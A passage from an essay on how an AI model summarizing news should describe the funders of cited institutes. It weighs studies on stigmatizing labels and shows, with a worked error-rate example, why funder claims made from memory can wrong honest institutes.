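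Some evidence supports the worry that labels stigmatize true reports. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, a low-confidence signal lowered the ratings of correct answers about as much as those of wrong ones. Lin and Zhang found, in an experiment with 433 people, that science texts with correct information seemed less credible when a label disclosed that AI had produced them. Labels can also fail to protect readers. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested AI labels in an experiment with 1,601 Americans and reached the conclusion in their title, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. Labels about funding may work differently from labels about AI, but both sets of results are a reason to avoid bare labels.

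A specific description of a source should stigmatize it less, because it gives readers something to reason about. "Which Dorrin's government funds" lets them see that the funding could bias a claim about who ruined the harvest but hardly matters for a gauge reading that others have confirmed. An assistant that has such confirmation should put it next to the claim to offset some of the stigma. It also has to describe Ulvania's institute in the same way, or the disclosure will slant the summary.

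The most serious objection is that the model may be wrong about who funds whom. Suppose governments fund 100 of 1,000 institutes. A model working from memory correctly names a government funder for 90 of those, and wrongly names one for 45 of the other 900. A third of its claims of government funding would be false, and each false claim could damage an honest institute.

An assistant should name a funder only if it has a document that identifies the funder, and it should link to that document. It should include the date if the funding may have changed, as in "which received money from Dorrin's government in 2025", and the share if the document gives it, because a funder that provides 5% of a budget has less influence than one that provides 90%. If the assistant only suspects a connection, it can write "the article does not say who funds the institute". This is true whether or not the suspicion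 is right, and it lets readers know what to look up.
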